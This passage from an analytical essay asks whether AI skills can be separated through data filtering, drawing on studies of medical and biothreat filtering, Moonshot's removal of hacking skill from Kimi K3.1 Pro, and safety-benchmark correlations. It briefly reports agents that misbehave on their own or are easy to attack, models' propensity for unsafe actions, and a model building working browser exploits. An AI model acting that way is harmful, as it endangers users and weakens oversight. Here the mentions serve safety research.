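| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| LAMBADA | 26.2 | 25.5 | 53.1 | 75.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 74.0 |

These results are close to a transfer matrix for pretraining, and they do not look like the effect of a single ability. The model pretrained on MMLU-like text scores 26.8 points higher on MMLU than the model pretrained on LAMBADA-like text, but 16.3 points lower on LAMBADA. If one ability determined both scores, the model with more of it would score higher on both tests.

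The MMLU column probably exaggerates the effect. Guessing gives 25% on that test, and models trained on 140 billion tokens are only just large enough to do better, so a small advantage can determine whether a model scores above chance at all. Some of the advantage may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which accounted for much of the newer models' lead in the fine-tuning experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Neither explanation works as well for TriviaQA, where models have to produce the answer themselves and scores still ranged from 15.6 to 48.8.

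Some skills did rise together. Training on text selected for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also gave high scores on the harder ARC-Challenge and on MMLU. Training on text selected for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, gave the best LAMBADA score (75.7) but an MMLU score barely above guessing (27.7). The ten benchmarks fall into a few clusters, and a developer using this method could favour one cluster over another more easily than one test over another in the same cluster.

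### The price on other tasks

The last row of the table shows that a developer can select data for all ten benchmarks at once and get a model that does nearly as well on each as a specialist. To see whether this lowered scores elsewhere, the Apple team tested models from larger training runs, of 1.4 trillion tokens, on 39 other benchmarks. The model trained on text selected for the ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten, with an average of 66.5, but third on the other 39, with 44.2. The model trained on text selected for the 39 averaged 65.0 on the ten and 46.4 on the 39, and the one trained on text chosen by an existing quality filter averaged 64.8 and 46.3.

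Selecting text for the ten benchmarks therefore left the model about 2 points lower on everything else than a rival trained with the same compute. This gap is modest, and it reflects gains the model missed rather than skills it lost. The results also give some support to the view that skills go together. Text selected for the 39 benchmarks worked at least as well on the ten standard ones as text chosen by a filter that other researchers had developed by testing on similar benchmarks. Much of what makes text useful therefore seems to be the same for many tasks.

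Effective compute alone does not determine every skill. If it did, better data would have the same effect as a fixed amount of extra compute on every test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting text for all ten benchmarks had the same effect as training on unfiltered text with 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, 5.2 times on MMLU and only 1.8 times on WinoGrande.

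Narrow selection also became less useful in larger training runs. At about 10²⁰ operations, keeping the top 3% of the text gave the best results. At 10²³ operations, the researchers expect the best share to be about 30%, because large models benefit more from variety. A developer of a leading model would therefore lose more by training on a narrow selection, and might get less specialisation from a broad one.

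The team also did not train the models further after pretraining. If every model got the same practice for each test, these specialists might become more alike, as the models of Zhang and colleagues did. A little practice should let a model catch up if it was only unfamiliar with the form of the questions, but not if its pretraining data included too little history for it to answer trivia questions.

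### Code that helps with more than coding

Developers commonly include program code in pretraining even for models that aren't mainly meant for programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that this code improves performance on non-programming tasks too, such as reasoning in ordinary language. This is an example of skills rising together. A developer who left the code out to get a model that reasons well but can't program would also weaken its reasoning.

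A plausible explanation is that code is unusually explicit about each step, and a later line often makes sense only to a reader who has kept track of the earlier ones. Learning to predict code may therefore exercise abilities that other reasoning also needs. If so, the benefit comes from shared elements, like the shared dice in Thomson's experiment, and coding and reasoning need not be the same ability.

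Mathematical text seems to have a similar effect. When the Apple team selected web pages that resembled a collection of school mathematics problems, the average on the ten standard benchmarks rose from 56.0 to 60.4. None of the ten is a mathematics test, though MMLU contains some mathematics questions. The mathematics itself may have helped, or the gain may have come from the format, since such pages tend to contain a question followed by an explanation of the answer, which is good preparation for almost any benchmark.

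Selecting pages that resembled GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had the opposite effect and lowered the average to 52.3. This need not contradict Aryabumi and colleagues, because adding some code to a broad mixture is a much smaller change than the Apple team made. The team worked with English web pages and kept only the best-matching tenth, so pages about software replaced nearly everything else. How much one kind of text helps other skills evidently depends on how much of it there is and on what it replaces, so a single number for the transfer from coding to reasoning would be misleading.

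### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Holding a skill down is harder than raising one, because a model can learn a subject from small amounts of text scattered through other documents. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, where earlier work had mostly filtered whole documents. They aimed to train models that know as little as possible about medicine but as much as possible about everything else, including biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that a developer might want to keep out.

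They first identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Another model wrote a short description of each feature and used the descriptions to pick out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This procedure is meant to label all three words in "insert the catheter" as medical, not just the last.

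Labelling an entire pretraining collection in this way would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a small sample and used it to train a classifier that needs far less compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an infection or to malicious software.

They tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens:

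- **Masking.** The model still reads a medical token as context for what follows, but gets no training in predicting it.
- **Removal.** A blank marker also takes the token's place, so the model never sees it.

The models trained on filtered data ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers compared them with models of the same sizes trained on unfiltered data. They measured each model's loss on medical articles, biology articles, and papers from other fields such as physics and philosophy. The better a model predicts a text, the lower its loss. They also gave the largest models some training in answering multiple-choice questions and then tested them on exams.

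On two medical exams, one Indian and one American, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't change noticeably, except for a slight drop in biology. When the researchers asked common health questions in ordinary words, models trained with token filtering were at least ten times less likely to answer correctly. One of these models attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

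Filtering whole documents was less precise than filtering tokens. Only 23% of documents had no medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged just 18% as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of useful text and still leaves in a good deal of medical text. Among models that were equally poor at medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology.

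Filtering out medical text still made the models worse at biology, and the loss grew as the filter became stricter. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. The strictest settings removed more of the remaining medicine but also more text from neighbouring fields, and the models got worse at predicting all kinds of text. Larger models lost less of their biology, apparently because they could learn it from the remaining text. The line between medicine and biology was also partly a matter of definition. The researchers counted virology and human physiology as medicine, for instance, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry as biology.

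### Measuring the gap in units of compute

Exam scores of 25% in medicine and 40% in biology don't measure how far apart the two skills are, because the exams differ in difficulty. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model at medicine.

In the unfiltered series, loss falls along a nearly straight line when both loss and compute are on logarithmic scales:

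L = k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss on medical text, C is training compute, and k and α are constants estimated from the unfiltered models. Suppose a filtered model used compute C_f and ended with a medical loss of L_f. The researchers find the point on the line where the loss is L_f and read off the compute there, C_b. The compute slowdown is

C_f / C_b = (L_f / L_u)^(1/α)

where L_u is the loss of an unfiltered model that used the same compute as the filtered one. The slowdown is 1 if filtering made no difference, and 100 if an unfiltered model could have learned as much medicine with a hundredth of the compute.

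For the largest models, removing medical tokens produced a slowdown by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with medical tokens removed predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. With document filtering, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

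The measure suits the question of whether skills can be trained apart because it uses the same unit for every skill. If a single ability determined every skill, filtering could only lower that ability, and the slowdown would be the same for medicine, biology and philosophy. A slowdown in the thousands on medicine, with little change in other subjects, is very hard to reconcile with a single ability. The measure also allows a comparison with the effect of scale, since the choice of data offsets a several-thousandfold difference in compute for medicine alone.

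The exact number deserves some caution because α is small, so modest differences in loss become enormous differences in compute. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a medical loss 56% above the unfiltered model's would mean a slowdown of about 7,000 times, and a loss 19% above it would mean a slowdown of about 30 times. An unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would also be smaller than any the researchers trained, so the figure seems to depend on extending the line beyond their data. Finally, masking and removal directly reduce the model's training in predicting medical words, so prediction loss is the measure that makes them look most effective. The exam results don't have this problem and point the same way, but they can't be converted into compute.

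The slowdown grew with model size, so the gap between medicine and everything else was wider in larger models. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### The same idea in a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons, a subject that developers do worry about. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter was simpler than token labelling. It flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could approve them.

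The usual multiple-choice test in this area can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored no lower on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

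Removing a skill after training is far less durable than filtering its subject out of the pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had lost it through existing post-training methods.

In another test, they wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and draw the right conclusion from it, because the models had practised that on every other subject.

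### Hacking skill in a frontier model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. The model had become better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both before releasing the model and kept the general coding tasks.

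Moonshot tests this skill by asking the model to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts scored 90.5%, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%.

| Model | Security material in the later training | Hacking tasks solved |
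|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | Not part of the comparison | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, test version | Kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Removed | 81.0% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might have shown a wider gap, since the unfiltered version was close to the maximum score. But the model still gained 48 points over its predecessor without the material, compared with 57 with it, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking came from something else.

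The obvious candidate explanation for Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting flaws is general training in coding and long tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Exploiting a flaw requires reading code closely, guessing what will go wrong, testing the guess and trying again, all of which are also part of ordinary programming. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws came from similar training.

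The comparison with medicine is not quite fair, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it presumably inherited what Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and the cuts affected only later training. Rathi and Radford's result on timing suggests that filtering this late is much weaker than filtering from the beginning. A version of Kimi trained from the beginning without text about software attacks might have scored well below 81%.

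Moonshot also had a more modest goal than Rathi and Radford. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is much easier than making the model ignorant of hacking. To tell how well hacking separates from coding, we would need the coding scores of both versions. The released model is still a strong programmer, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If the test version scored about the same, the cuts lowered the hacking score by 9.5 points with almost no loss in coding. If it scored much higher, the cuts weakened the model more generally.

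### Is knowledge easier to separate than reasoning?

Filtering worked best on medicine and biological threats, which are largely bodies of fact, and least well on hacking, which depends heavily on problem-solving. This is to be expected, because a fact such as an interaction between two drugs appears in a small number of texts, nearly all of them recognisably medical, and a model that never reads those texts has little chance of working it out. Careful step-by-step reasoning, however, appears in mathematics, legal arguments, repair manuals and detective stories, so a filter that removed all of it would leave very little to train on.

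The results of benchmark targeting fit this fairly well. Depending on which benchmark the Apple team selected text for, scores varied by 33 points on TriviaQA but by less than 8 on WinoGrande, which needs language understanding more than facts. The team suggests that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. Their compute multipliers fit the split between knowledge and reasoning less well. Selection improved scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, as much as a ninefold increase in compute would, but the gain on WebQuestions, which asks for plain facts, was equivalent to less than a threefold increase. Everyday physical know-how may be concentrated in certain kinds of page, such as household advice, so how widely a skill is spread through the data may matter more than whether we call it knowledge or reasoning.

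Despite this contrast, reasoning is not a single skill, since training a finished model on mathematics can improve one part of its reasoning and harm another. But it seems hard to keep a model from learning to reason in one field while it learns to reason in all the others.

None of these studies tried to filter out a single skill. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, which is not the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, and that existing tests of filtering mostly measure knowledge. To filter out a skill such as long-range planning, a developer would first have to find the texts that teach it, and those texts might have no common subject. Methods exist for tracing a model's abilities to particular training examples, but these experiments did not use them to choose what to remove.

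The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Researchers have filtered from the start and kept everything else the same only in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which are too weak to work out missing facts by reasoning. A much stronger model might reconstruct some medicine from biology and chemistry, or learn it from the few passages that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise the second possibility, saying that the benefit of filtering, which grew with model size in their experiments, could shrink again in models that need only a handful of examples. Filtering also matters less the better a model is at using what it reads, because the model could look up what it doesn't know, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when given the abstract.

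## What does the factor imply for plans to develop some skills first?

Some researchers want AI that helps with safety to arrive before AI that can do serious harm. If a model's skills could only improve together, they would be unlikely to achieve this through training. But such plans don't require skills to be fully separate, and correlations between models are relevant to only some of the reasons for doubting that the plans can work.

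### What such a plan needs

The approach is called differential technology development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) present it as a tool for governments, research funders and companies. They take climate policy as their example, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from older ones. They suggest handling other technological risks similarly, by delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

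In an online summary of their preprint on differential technology development, Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology, defensive technologies protect people without modifying it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. To use this approach, someone has to foresee a technology's effects and be able to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of some harmful technologies.

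*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, applies the idea to AI. Forethought wants to speed up the development of tools for forecasting and fact-checking, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for tackling particular risks, for example by automating alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). It suggests collecting specialised training data, writing benchmarks for the relevant skills, and persuading companies to devote compute to them. It also suggests building better user interfaces and helping institutions adopt the tools. Better interfaces and help with adoption could bring a tool into use sooner even if nobody could change one skill of a model without changing the rest.

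A plan of this kind needs one skill to be far enough ahead at a particular time. Suppose a safety skill starts at a points and a dangerous skill at b, and both gain v points a month. The safety skill becomes useful at A points, and the dangerous one becomes a threat at B. The safety skill's lead, in months, is then

lead = [(B − b) − (A − a)] / v

Raising *a* by 5 points lengthens the lead by 5/*v* months, whatever the thresholds are. The two skills remain perfectly correlated over time. However, if the dangerous skill would otherwise have arrived a year before the other, a gain of a few months won't reverse the order.

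### Do safety scores just follow general capability?

The best correlational evidence for a sceptic comes from *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and wanted to find out which safety benchmarks allow this. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component explained about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation of each safety benchmark with this score and, for the 21 models that had an estimate, with training compute.

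The table gives a selection of their results. Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
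| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
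| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so the first five safety benchmarks follow general capability at least as closely as an ordinary test does. The last row means that more capable models know more about dangerous biology.

A sceptic could argue from these results that helpful skills and dangerous ones seem inseparable. Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA in experiments on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on both rise with the general factor, and so does knowledge relevant to weapons.

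Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure general capability, and they want new benchmarks to report their correlation with it. They advise safety researchers to leave problems that bigger models will probably solve anyway and work on those that will persist or get worse. They define safety research by goals that are "empirically separable" from general progress, and they cite earlier methods that made models more robust without making them more capable. Their advice only makes sense if developers can improve some properties of a model separately from its general capability.

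Their data also can't establish that the skills have to develop together, because they are correlations between finished models. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and a range that wide strengthens almost any correlation with scale. The correlation of −0.88 for biological knowledge applies when developers make no special effort to keep that knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues did make that effort, and their filtered models lacked the knowledge but scored no lower on general tests.

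The correlation can also depend heavily on how researchers measure a property. Calibration, for instance, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had one of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

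Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower is better, so the stronger model gets a better score even though the two are equally well calibrated.

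Later work on AI agents has found looser links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between models' propensity for unsafe actions and their LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes. Claude 4 Sonnet had a very high rating but a much lower propensity for unsafe actions than most models rated above it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, reports that in several benchmarks the more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) is the most relevant of the three because it concerns the effects of targeted training. It finds that fine-tuning aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict.

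However, most of these tests measure how a model behaves, while Forethought's plan concerns what a model can do for people. None of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* directly tests forecasting, negotiation or alignment research.

### Impossible, too costly, or unlikely to be chosen

A skewed model is unusually strong or weak at a chosen skill for its general level. Someone who doubts that developers can build one could mean that it is impossible, that it costs too much, or that developers could afford to but won't, because customers and competition reward broad models.

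Only experiments that change a model's training can settle whether it is impossible to train skills apart, and one clear success is enough to refute the general claim. Token-level filtering of medical text is such a success, at least in small models and for a subject made up largely of facts. Some particular pairs of skills could still be impossible to separate. Alignment research and ordinary AI research, for example, may need so many of the same abilities that no practical training separates them.

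Training a model to favor some skills might reduce its general performance too much to be worthwhile. To measure the loss, researchers need to compare skewed and unskewed models trained with the same compute. When the Apple team selected pretraining text for ten benchmarks, scores on 39 others were about 2 points lower. Correlations between models are very weak evidence of how large this loss is. If most models have similar profiles, that could be because skewing greatly reduces general performance or because few developers have tried it.

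The general factor is useful evidence that developers are unlikely to choose to develop some skills first, since the models in the data reflect what developers chose to build. The "everything at once" explanation depends on customers wanting breadth, and if they still do, the correlations should persist. But past choices don't show what developers would do if a government, a donor or a large customer paid them to build something different.

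The record also leaves out some specialised models. Epoch AI's general index includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It names Cursor's Tab, which completes code, as a prominent specialised model.

Developers of general-purpose models have chosen to make them somewhat uneven. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general level would predict. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, however, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general level in that subject. A developer can evidently maintain one strength for years, but may also come under pressure to fix weaknesses.

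Customers may not reward breadth as much as this explanation assumes. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited set of sectors. Their benchmark *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests 11 valuable fields and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The 11 fields include alignment, but also cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself. If they are right, the market will pay for models that are stronger in some fields than in others, but it won't necessarily favour the skills that reduce risk.

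### From a skill gap to months

Statisticians would usually judge how large a skew is by comparing it with the spread among similar models, but someone planning the order in which skills arrive needs to compare it with the speed of progress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with the same compute differ in their relative strength at some skill by a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer uses targeted training to raise the skill by 5 points. That is 2.5 standard deviations, which would put the model ahead of about 99% of its peers. But suppose too that the general level of the best models rises by 15 points a year. An ordinary model will then match the specialist in

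12 × 5 / 15 = 4 months

The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps and other rates of progress, all of them invented.

| Skill gap | In standard deviations | Months at 10 points a year | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 points | 2.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 points | 7.5 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If progress doubles in speed, the same gap lasts half as long, but models may also gain more capability in each month of it.

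Real scores allow a rough version of this calculation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* rates models in single subjects on the same scale as its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap of 6 points. Epoch AI fixes the general score of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief*, give 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. That is a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or 1.6 a month. At that rate, Astra's mathematics was a little under four months ahead of its software engineering.

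This is only an estimate. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, so the true rate of improvement may be lower and the gap may represent more time. A subject score can also be based on as few as two benchmarks. Epoch AI scales every subject to improve at the general pace, so the scores can't be used to tell whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering.

Raw percentages are harder to convert, because scores follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's formula is

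expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. If α is 0.1 and D is 160 (invented values), a rise in C from 160 to 165 lifts the score from 50% to 62%. A rise from 180 to 185 lifts it only from 88% to 92%, though both take the same time at a steady rate of progress. The same correction makes Moonshot's removal of security material look more effective. In percentage points it took away about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking over Kimi K3, but if the hacking test follows this kind of curve, it took away about 27%.

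For experiments that measure a skew in compute, the conversion is

years = log(compute slowdown) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grew tenfold a year (another invented figure), the 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering would amount to a delay of about 3.8 years, and the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering to about 1.5 years. Limiting what a model learns about a subject from the start of training might therefore provide a much longer delay than the skews visible in today's leading models. But the delay would apply only to the developer that filtered, and nobody has shown that it would be as long in a frontier model.

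If training raises the safety skill by x points and transfer raises the dangerous skill by a fraction f of that, the lead grows by only x(1 − f) points. With x = 5, f = 0.6 and progress of 15 points a year, the lead grows by 1.6 months, compared with 4 months without transfer. The plan adds no lead if f is 1, and it shrinks the lead if f is greater than 1.

### Would a few months matter?

Forethought thinks plans to develop some skills first could make a difference. It doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. It expects only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but thinks many months or even years may be possible for those the market neglects. Its main argument is that a small boost could change which of two capabilities comes first, and that even a brief lead helps if it comes at a critical time.

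A short lead could matter in cybersecurity. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 identified flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. A defender who can find and distribute fixes a few weeks sooner leaves attackers less time to build such attacks.

The safety researchers Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* quotes this aim and their admission that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". Greenblatt and Stastny think an AI that does alignment research well must be good at AI research and at messy conceptual problems, and that it is safer to hand such work to a less capable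 model. The post's author praises them for being open about the trade-off but thinks the plan is a bad idea. Skill at AI research would also help to build more powerful AI, so f could be close to 1. Forethought considers negotiation tools a safer choice because they contribute little to general AI progress.

The opposing worry is that general progress will erase any lead. Forethought itself gives reasons for this worry in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Companies may already be doing the most promising work, or may cut back once someone else funds it. Automation may later make the same work easy to reproduce, and a new kind of model may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that good datasets should stay useful for longer than improvements designed for one model.

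Safety research may also start out behind capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. It argues that capabilities research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on criteria such as how much companies want to automate them, then combined the ratings using weights chosen by judgement. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to rely on it heavily. If it is right, a plan to put safety research ahead must first close that gap. To help with this, the author wants safety researchers to build their own tools and companies to give them special access to models.

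It is easier to develop a helpful skill early than to delay a dangerous one. One developer can produce the first good tool for alignment research, and others can then use it, but delaying a dangerous skill requires every capable developer to refrain from developing it. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model has the cybersecurity skills that the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. If all the makers of closed models stopped improving those skills today and open-weight developers kept their present pace, the pause would delay further progress by about half a year.
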